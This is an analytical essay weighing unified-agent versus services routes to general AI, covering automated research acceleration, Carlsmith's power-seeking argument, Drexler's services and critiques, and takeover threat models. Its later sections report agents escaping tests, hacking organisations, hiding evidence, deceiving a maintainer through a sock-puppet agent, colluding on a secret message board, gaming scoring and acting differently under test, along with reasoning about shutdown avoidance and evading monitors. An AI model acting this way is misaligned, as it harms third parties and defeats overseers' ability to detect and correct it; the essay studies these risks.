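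The test for general AI is harder to meet than Legg's and easier than the panel's. A system doesn't have to be able to do every occupation or outperform the top tenth of professionals, but it does need good judgement and the ability to learn on the job, because most cognitive work depends on them.

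## How much does automated AI research speed up either path?

Legg's date and the panel's both depend on how fast AI improves, and AI now does some of the research that improves it. Good's self-improving machine and Drexler's research services both rely on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up this research. People would direct the services, whereas a unified agent would pursue improvement as its own goal.

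### When does progress feed on itself?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines a version of the loop that needs no new chips. Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff also covered chips. Eth and Davidson assume that AI can already do all AI research without people. It then improves network designs, training methods and data so that the same chips achieve more. Better AI finds improvements faster, but each new improvement takes more work because the easiest ones are found first.

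Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling of effort takes 12 months, and software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same chips. For simplicity, suppose also that the pace of research changes only at the end of each round. Each round needs twice as much effort as the last, but AI works 2^r times as fast, so round n takes:

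12 × 2^((n − 1)(1 − r)) months

| Round | Length if r = 0.7 | Efficiency afterwards | Length if r = 1.3 | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1.6 | 12 months | 2.5 |
| 2 | 14.8 months | 2.6 | 9.7 months | 6.1 |
| 3 | 18.2 months | 4.3 | 7.9 months | 15 |
| 4 | 22.4 months | 7.0 | 6.4 months | 37 |
| 5 | 27.6 months | 11 | 5.2 months | 91 |

AI keeps improving when r is 0.7, but the five rounds take almost eight years, compared with about three and a half when r is 1.3. Taken literally, the formula implies that infinitely many rounds would happen within 64 months when r is 1.3. In practice, researchers would presumably run short of good ideas and r would fall, so we can't tell from a starting value above 1 how far progress would go.

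Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how quickly software has improved in several areas of computer science with how quickly the number of researchers has grown. If efficiency doubled every 10 months and research effort every 12, for example, r would be 1.2. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. But researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year. If that produced part of the improvement, r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing.

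Progress could be very fast even with a low r. Forethought expects that soon after full automation, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. With r at 0.7, that would bring a burst of progress that later fades.

A high r might not be enough, because experiments need chips and training a new model can take months. If each generation takes three months to train, there can be only four a year, however quickly AI comes up with ideas. Forethought thinks better algorithms could shorten both experiments and training. If the first generation took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of them would fit into six months. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner can't also use it to train a larger model.

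### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

No company has fully automated its research yet, but METR has tried to measure how much partial automation is already speeding up Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

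METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

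The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. None of these figures is precise, because the index has no natural unit and its benchmarks are running out of questions that are hard for the best models.

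METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, and without AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

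People were still directing this research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The feedback loop in AI research can therefore speed up without a unified agent in charge. Drexler expected this when he described services automating research one task at a time.

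Outsiders can't check METR's central conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because publishing it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. According to Mowshowitz, however, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not looking to confirm its own forecast.

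### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing or other inputs. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, thought its results showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

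In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the factor-of-2 threshold.

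On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Since the announcement relies partly on a forecast, it is weaker evidence that research has already doubled in speed than METR's measurements are.

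### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. In each task, a model describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on a single chip. The model then reads the results and chooses the next experiment. It can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

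The eight tasks come from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious instructions. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt them with the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison. If that attempt needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

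Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

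However, the quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating. Models now need much less computing to match a given result, but the best result they can reach within the limit is improving no faster than before. This is more useful to a company that wants to speed up known kinds of gains than to one that needs a discovery its experts could not make.

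*TasteVal* also gives the model a problem, and choosing which problem to work on may be harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. The test measures agreement with researchers' opinions, not how the projects turned out, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could also score badly.

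### If only part of research gets faster

Speeding up one part of research can have a limited effect on the whole. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and discussing results, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, spending all their time on the other work would only double the number of projects they finish.

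The limit is a little higher if extra code can partly replace other work. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 for software. At that value, unlimited code would raise output by 26% if human work stayed the same. Researchers who no longer had to code could also double their other work, so their output would rise to about 2.5 times its original level (2 × 1.26).

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If projects needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of useful code could only double. So either code can replace some of the other work, or much of the new code adds little. Economists often use a formula that allows more substitution:

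research output = √(code × other work)

If all the extra code is useful and other work stays the same, output rises to 2.8 times its previous level. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold and output doubles. If, in addition, half of that code is useless, output rises by only 41%.

These figures are for researchers' output, which is only one input to better AI. Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster the researchers must be. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that growth in computing and better algorithms each used to contribute one doubling over some period. Progress twice as fast means four doublings in the same period. If growth in computing still supplies one, algorithms have to supply the other three.

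Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If labour and computing for experiments are equally important, as in the square-root formula, and computing grows no faster than before, researchers have to work nine times as fast to find algorithms three times as fast. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner.

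That is far more than the 2.8 times that coding alone might provide. AI may already be helping a lot with the rest of research, or progress may have accelerated less than METR thinks. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation implies that researchers work only about 3.2 times as fast, which is close to what coding could explain.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up from AI at about 12 times, according to Cotra. But such estimates can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers were using much weaker AI than Anthropic's staff use now, and had less experience with it.

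Bottlenecks can also shrink as AI gets better at other parts of research. In the fixed-proportions example, making everything except coding twice as fast would raise the maximum overall speedup from two times to four. *TasteVal* suggests that AI is starting to speed up experimental work, and a compute multiplier of 2.3 also lets researchers do more with the same number of chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes, but Anthropic redacted much of that analysis.

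Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that AI's help with research grows faster than the research gets harder. METR's public figures can't confirm that, because one faster year could be the start of further acceleration or of a new, steady pace.

### Faster progress at what?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects automated research to improve AI mainly at things a lab can measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. An isolated lab could keep raising its models' test scores without making the models much better at running a company or curing a disease.

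Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let it practise most jobs. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating, for example, but few complete records of negotiations and how they turned out. Code is an exception because the text is the work. Reed compares training a model on writing about other jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

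Reed thinks learning more from each example wouldn't help if there are no relevant examples. He thinks simulations wouldn't help either, because a lab can't tell whether success in them carries over to the real world. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a software benchmark. Some information also doesn't exist until a product is on sale, because customers reveal what they want through their choices.

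People learn unfamiliar jobs after they start, and automated research might find a way for AI to do the same, so that it needs much less data in advance. Reed doubts that a lab could recognise such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But a lab could invent thousands of games, programming languages and simulated businesses, and measure how quickly a model learned each one. Whether that skill would carry over to ordinary jobs depends on how much the abilities involved have in common, which we can't determine from benchmark correlations.

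More than a billion people use AI companies' products, and businesses such as Andon's shops produce the kind of experience that Reed thinks AI lacks. Reed agrees that AI could become superhuman through this kind of use, but expects it to take longer. A company could run a thousand shops at once to collect more data, but it would still have to wait a year to see the results of a one-year plan, even if AI research became ten times faster.

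METR's assessment can't settle this disagreement because it covers well-specified tasks, where Reed also expects fast progress. METR also did not show that other abilities are improving more slowly. Evidence against Reed would have to come from work that is hard to grade, and the staff ratings in METR's November results were too coarse to show whether progress on such work had doubled. *TasteVal* has the same limitation as METR's assessment, since Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results.

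If Reed is right, automated research would speed up coding and mathematics first, and AI companies would enter other industries one at a time to collect the data they need. General AI would then arrive as something more like Drexler's growing collection of services. If automated research instead produced a general way to learn on the job, one agent could quickly gain many of the missing abilities.

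## What extreme risks does each picture make plausible?

A single agent that could learn any job might pursue a long-term goal its developers didn't intend, and people would then be in its way. Its capability alone would not make it dangerous. A collection of AI services could be dangerous even without such a goal, because people could misuse it or hand too many decisions to it. It could also develop aims that none of its parts has.

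### Long-term goals and power

Suppose an agent's goal is to make as much profit as possible from a shop over ten years, and at the start of each year there is a 10% chance that its owner switches it off permanently. On average, it will run the shop for 5.9 of the ten years, so finding a way to stop the owner from switching it off would raise its expected profit by 71%. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal even though nobody told the agent to pursue it, because it helps with almost anything else the agent might be trying to do.

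How much an agent gains by preventing shutdown depends on how long its goal lasts. At the same rate of shutdowns, the chance that the owner switches off an agent during an hour-long translation task is about one in 80,000. The agent would lose more by spending one second on preventing shutdown than by ignoring the risk.

Carlsmith lists four more instrumental goals, following Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro: keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Simple AI systems have already learned to acquire resources. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, rewarding one team only for staying hidden and the other only for finding them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps around them. The hiders locked away ramps they had no use for, so that the seekers couldn't climb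 them.

An AI with a faulty goal may not seek power. Carlsmith imagines one that manages an electricity grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it serves. That would be harmful but would not threaten humanity. The danger would be much greater if the system also hacked into other computers to improve its plans, or blocked the engineers who tried to correct it.

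Carlsmith treats the link between faulty goals and power as a hypothesis about most advanced agents. It could fail if training taught an agent never to consider plans that involve seizing power, much as most people never consider murder. But the agent would still understand that power would help, and it would have to ignore that fact every time it made a plan. Some critics point out that many people aren't especially power-hungry. Carlsmith replies that how much power someone seeks depends on their abilities and circumstances as well as their goals. The restraint of people who could never take over a country is therefore weak evidence about how agents with that ability would behave.

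An agent of this kind would resist efforts to contain it, unlike an ordinary industrial hazard such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't respond to the cleanup. If the agent needed its developers' approval before it could act in the world, it would have a reason to behave well in every test, so good test results would be weak evidence of what it would do once approved.

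### What speed adds

Carlsmith's concern doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff, but rapid progress would leave less time to fix faults. If people need a year to notice a dangerous tendency, find its cause and fix it, they can do this ten times in a ten-year takeoff but only once in a one-year takeoff.

He uses the term "warning shots" for early incidents in which weaker systems seek power and people stop them. Such incidents are useful because they show what current training fails to prevent, but they may not be enough, even if progress is slow. Penalising a model for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that developers can detect. More capable models would also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice, so fewer incidents could mean either that models had become safer or that they were hiding more. Some companies might also carry on despite the warnings. In the case of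 climate change, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree on the problem by the 1980s, but that agreement did not solve it.

Faster progress also makes any lead more valuable. If effective compute grows threefold a year, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival has 1.7 times as much as the rival. At 12-fold growth it has 3.5 times as much, and at 100-fold growth ten times as much. A company with such a lead, or an agent that had escaped its control, might be able to act before anyone else could match it.

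People could lose control even if no one was far ahead. Carlsmith points out that no single person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. Many competing AI systems could leave humanity in the same position.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned these concerns into six premises about what will happen by 2070. They involve APS systems, his term for AI that surpasses people at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes all the earlier premises are true.

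| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Main reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems may do the work instead |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
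| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier incidents may prompt repairs |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | People may contain the damage |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future may still turn out well |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. When Carlsmith tried low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He would have added a percentage point or two to the 5.1% for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate above 10%.

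The first premise looks much more likely after five years of rapid progress. A fast arrival would also make the fourth and fifth more likely, because people would have less time to learn from small incidents and contain large ones. Carlsmith was less sure of the fifth if takeoff is slow. The second premise could be false if general AI came as a collection of services, since he lists the use of modular, specialised systems as one way it could fail.

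The last two columns below are an illustration with invented numbers, not anyone's forecast.

| Premise | Carlsmith in 2021 | Fast arrival | Mostly services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 95% | 95% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 60% | 40% |
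| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 13% | 3% |

On these numbers, catastrophe is about a quarter as likely with services as with a fast arrival of APS systems. But the 30% may make services look too safe, because several systems working together can also count as APS. Companies already see a reason to build agents with open-ended goals, as Andon did for its shops.

The 3% also excludes some dangers. Carlsmith's argument covers only AI that seeks power because its goals are faulty, so it leaves out people using obedient AI to do harm and people losing their influence even though no AI is trying to take it.

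### Why services might be safer

Drexler agrees that a goal can lead to dangerous instrumental goals. He recalls a conversation around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky pointed out that a machine trying to play the best possible chess could do better by turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery.

But Drexler thinks people have drawn the wrong conclusion from another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a superintelligent system can have a very small goal, such as translating one sentence. That system would gain nothing from extra resources next year because its goal doesn't extend that far. Drexler thinks nearly all practical tasks have natural limits like this, including those involved in managing other services, such as consulting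 a user, choosing a system for a job and checking the quality of the result.

The collection as a whole would still have tendencies that resemble instrumental goals. Companies keep useful software running and scrap software that causes trouble, so the programs that last are the ones that avoid disruption. Services attract resources by being useful, and competition improves the technology. Drexler calls these tendencies "tropisms", the word for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. He thinks treating them as a will would be like saying that an ecosystem or the world economy has one. He also thinks it is circular to argue that the collection would turn itself into an agent to pursue them, because only something already an agent would do that.

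This argument gives good reason to doubt that a powerful collection must have a plan. It gives weaker reason to think the collection would be safe, since an economy can destroy a fishery without anyone intending it.

Drexler's next safeguard is competition between AI systems. Systems that check one another might collude to deceive people, but he argues that such collusion is fragile when there are many systems with different histories and roles, and any one of them can expose the others. He would have some systems propose answers and others look for faults. Each would receive only the information its task required, and none would remember earlier problems.

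Suppose each of five critics has a 50% chance of going along with a deception. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five do is about 3%. If they are copies of one model and always choose alike, the chance is 50%, and the four extra critics add no protection. This is a more serious problem now than it was in 2019, because so many services share a few base models.

OpenAI has already seen a form of collusion. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), a group of its models set up a secret message board during a test of their cybersecurity skills and exchanged ideas for cheating, and staff didn't notice for weeks. Drexler's design would not have allowed a shared message board, so the incident is not a fair test of it. But a company that doesn't take his precautions can't count on rivalry between its models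 to prevent collusion.

People are the last safeguard. In Drexler's picture they choose among competing plans, with help from advisers that gain nothing by misleading them.

### Drexler's own list of dangers

Drexler never claimed that services would be harmless. His 2019 report has a chapter on their "ample risks", which include:

- **Dangerous agents.** People could use services to build a general, self-modifying agent with harmful goals.
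- **Malicious people.** Services could help them do more damage, though other services could help to detect and stop them.
- **Disruption.** Services could threaten jobs, privacy or military security even when nobody means any harm.
- **Seduction.** Services could supply addictive games or appealing falsehoods to people who welcome them.
- **Accidental agents.** Connected services could start to behave like an agent although nobody intended it.

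In that chapter, he describes only the first danger as possibly existential. Malicious people might also pose an existential danger if a service could help them design a weapon capable of killing billions. The danger would then depend on the worst user. If 100 million people had access and one in ten million wanted to design such a weapon, there would be ten such people. Drexler's bounded goals would not help, because the service would be doing what its user asked.

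He also thinks agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, would be especially hard to deal with. People may build such agents on purpose, so developers can't prevent them just by making each service well.

### When people only hold the stop button

A chief executive might start by choosing among strategies that an AI proposes. If the AI's strategies became good enough, the executive's changes would only make them worse. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo argued that companies would then have no reason to keep the executive. Narrow systems would merge into larger ones that make decisions and carry them out, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo added that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

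Suppose half the companies in an industry keep human executives and grow by 20% a year, while the other half do without them and grow by 30%. The two halves start at the same size. After ten years, companies without human executives make up 69% of the industry, and after 20 years 83%, even if no company switches from one approach to the other.

This result depends on how much people slow a company down. One reader of Ngo's essay thought they would slow it only a little, because a person could check the AI's plan the way a driver checks directions from a navigation app. Ngo replied that the AI would then be running the company as its chief executive, and the person would be like a board of directors, able to stop it. Something similar has happened on a small scale in Anthropic's coding tool, where an automated check has largely replaced human approval of commands.

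Ngo was also worried about the service that assigns work to the others. To combine services for an unfamiliar task, this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world. It might also have to supervise a complicated plan for a long time, so developers couldn't easily train it on short tasks alone. If it ended up with a long-term goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo expected Drexler to answer that the overseer would also consist of bounded services, which leaves open whether that version could compete with an undivided one.

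Judging by today's lead agents, an overseer's goal can be either finite or open-ended. The agent that directed Anthropic's thousand-agent mathematics team had a single theorem to prove, while the ones that run Andon's shops have to keep making a profit. Competition is more likely to push companies towards open-ended goals, because there is no natural point at which to stop seeking profit.

Despite these objections, Ngo thought a superintelligence made of services was significantly less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. But he expected people to build unified agents eventually, and thought those agents would overtake the services.

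### Which services arrive first?

Wei Dai thought the safety of a services world would depend on the order in which services arrive, because some would reduce risk and others would increase it. Dai suspected that many protective services, particularly those that help people avoid their own mistakes, would need high-level general reasoning, whereas many dangerous ones would only have to solve technical problems. If so, the dangerous services would tend to come first, and Drexler's period of preparation might begin without the protective services it needs.

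Dai concluded that the services path could be quite unsafe and hard to make safe. Dai thought a unified agent would be more dangerous by default, but that enough safety research might solve the problem. This is the opposite of Drexler's advice, though Dai thought nobody could predict the order of services with much confidence until very late.

AI has progressed faster on work that a program can check, which gives Dai's argument some support. It is easier to check whether an AI has found a software flaw than whether its political advice is subtly biased. But some protective work, such as repairing the flaw or proving that a program is secure, is as easy to check as an attack. Dai's concern is therefore strongest where the danger is manipulation or bad decisions, and weaker where there is a technical defence.

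### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if every AI did what its owner asked. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to spread their ideas. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them do so.

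Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would cost it most of its income, so it has to take workers seriously. If AI companies later pay 95% of all taxes and wages supply only 5%, the same strike would cost the government far less. People may still have the vote, but the government has less to lose by ignoring them.

One loss of influence can lead to another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and the laws they obtain may let them replace more workers. There may never be a moment that looks like a takeover, so people may not know when to resist. In this more worrying version of Drexler's tropisms, the economy moves away from what people need even though it has no will.

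People might not let this happen. If AI obeys its owners, its income still belongs to people, and voters could tax and share that income while they have the power to do so. Honest AI advisers could warn people about the trend and help them organise. Ownership might also be so concentrated that a small group stays in control while everyone else loses influence. That would be terrible for most people, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control to AI.

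The argument also requires AI to replace people almost everywhere. If *AI as Normal Technology* is right that adoption will take decades, people will have much more time to change course. But they may not use that time, because gradual change gives them fewer obvious reasons to act now.

### Groups that act as one agent

Drexler's accidental agents could also arise from many AI systems working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses such groups as one possible route from human-level AI to superintelligence. If AI systems become more efficient by specialising, they will have to cooperate, and the paper suggests that "group-agency may easily emerge" as a result.

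The group could coordinate through a market, with agents responding to prices, or through central planning. Large human organisations need layers of managers because one person can't speak to thousands of employees. An AI chief executive could communicate with all its workers, who might be copies of it. The group could also use the resources it saved by specialising to add more members, which would allow further specialisation.

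Companies already behave somewhat like agents, but Carlsmith notes that human abilities and values limit and guide them in important ways, which would not be true of a company made up entirely of AI. A group that kept repeating whatever had helped it grow could end up acquiring resources and resisting interference, even if each member was only doing its own bounded task.

Genewein and colleagues do not claim that this will happen. They point out that today's AI groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising, and that it is still unclear how much more a group of similar models can achieve than one of them alone. The agents on Moltbook mostly ignored one another, which would have made it hard for them to conspire.

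A group can also be very capable without being an agent. Markets allocate resources better than any participant could, but a market doesn't plan around attempts to close it. A dangerous group would need some way to keep a goal and adjust when people tried to stop it. The simplest way is to have a lead agent that directs the others, so the most plausible group agents look much like Ngo's overseer.

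### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, Anthropic said its models had escaped from a test and hacked three organisations on their own, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents the week before. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation had also found that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

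*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent published malicious code while trying to complete a challenge. A maintainer of the software became an obstacle. The agent hid the evidence, then created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and tried to convince the maintainer that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

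This case is a problem for the view that bounded tasks prevent instrumental goals. The agent had one challenge to complete and, as far as anyone knows, no goals beyond it. A short task gives an agent little reason to guard against a rare shutdown, but a strong reason to get past someone who is blocking it now. If a maintainer would reject 80% of such requests, a deception that always worked would raise the chance of success from 20% to 100%, however short the task was. Drexler could reply that a properly bounded objective also penalises side effects, but the incidents suggest that developers haven't yet managed to train models that reliably respect such limits.

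The incidents are much weaker evidence about takeover. A model that breaks into a computer to finish a test may have learned only that finishing tests earns a reward, and it may have no aims that last beyond the test. To take over, an AI would have to hide its aims long enough to gain a great deal of money, computing power or human support, then keep control while people tried to stop it. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion of damage, and the incidents caused far less.

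These are the kind of warning shots that Carlsmith hoped people would see early, and companies have responded to some of them. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

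OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to shelve its predecessor shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons. But outsiders can't tell from the new release whether OpenAI removed the cause of the deception or only the forms its tests can detect.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, warned in a November 2026 lecture in Toronto of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. His definition of a takeover, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), is that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks the chance of this is roughly even if AI development continues as fast as possible.

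In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless they slowed down. If nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, the full-speed figures imply that a superintelligence arriving that soon would be more than 30% likely to take over. Christiano thinks no single current method is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

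Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. It would therefore not need an army of its own at the start. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies. Either one unified agent or a group of agents could act this way.

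Christiano bases his warning partly on the pace of progress. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he cited METR's assessment of Anthropic and hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. In one scenario he described in Toronto, AI goes from having fairly moderate effects to being superhuman within a few months.

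This evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show that AI will soon be as good at politics or war. In the interview, Christiano argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to control. An APS system might not need political or military skill if it was exceptional at hacking and scientific research.

His other reasons concern the people and methods meant to keep AI under control. Training rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from helping people, and models are learning to exploit the scoring. Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently during them, so developers may not see how they would act in ordinary use. The 2026 incidents support this part of his argument fairly well. His estimate of takeover risk also depends on how often he thinks such behaviour would turn into a lasting attempt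 to gain control, and whether he thinks people could stop it.

Christiano also worries that companies couldn't stop safely even if they wanted to. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company paused because its model was dangerous, another country could steal the model or the methods and continue. Even without theft, competition could also keep a company from pausing, because each developer can tell itself that somebody else will go ahead anyway.

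Christiano therefore wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks would take at least several months and possibly six to twelve. He thinks developers should slow down now because they may be unable to when the danger is more obvious. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but says he is speaking as a private citizen, and he admits that few people share his view.
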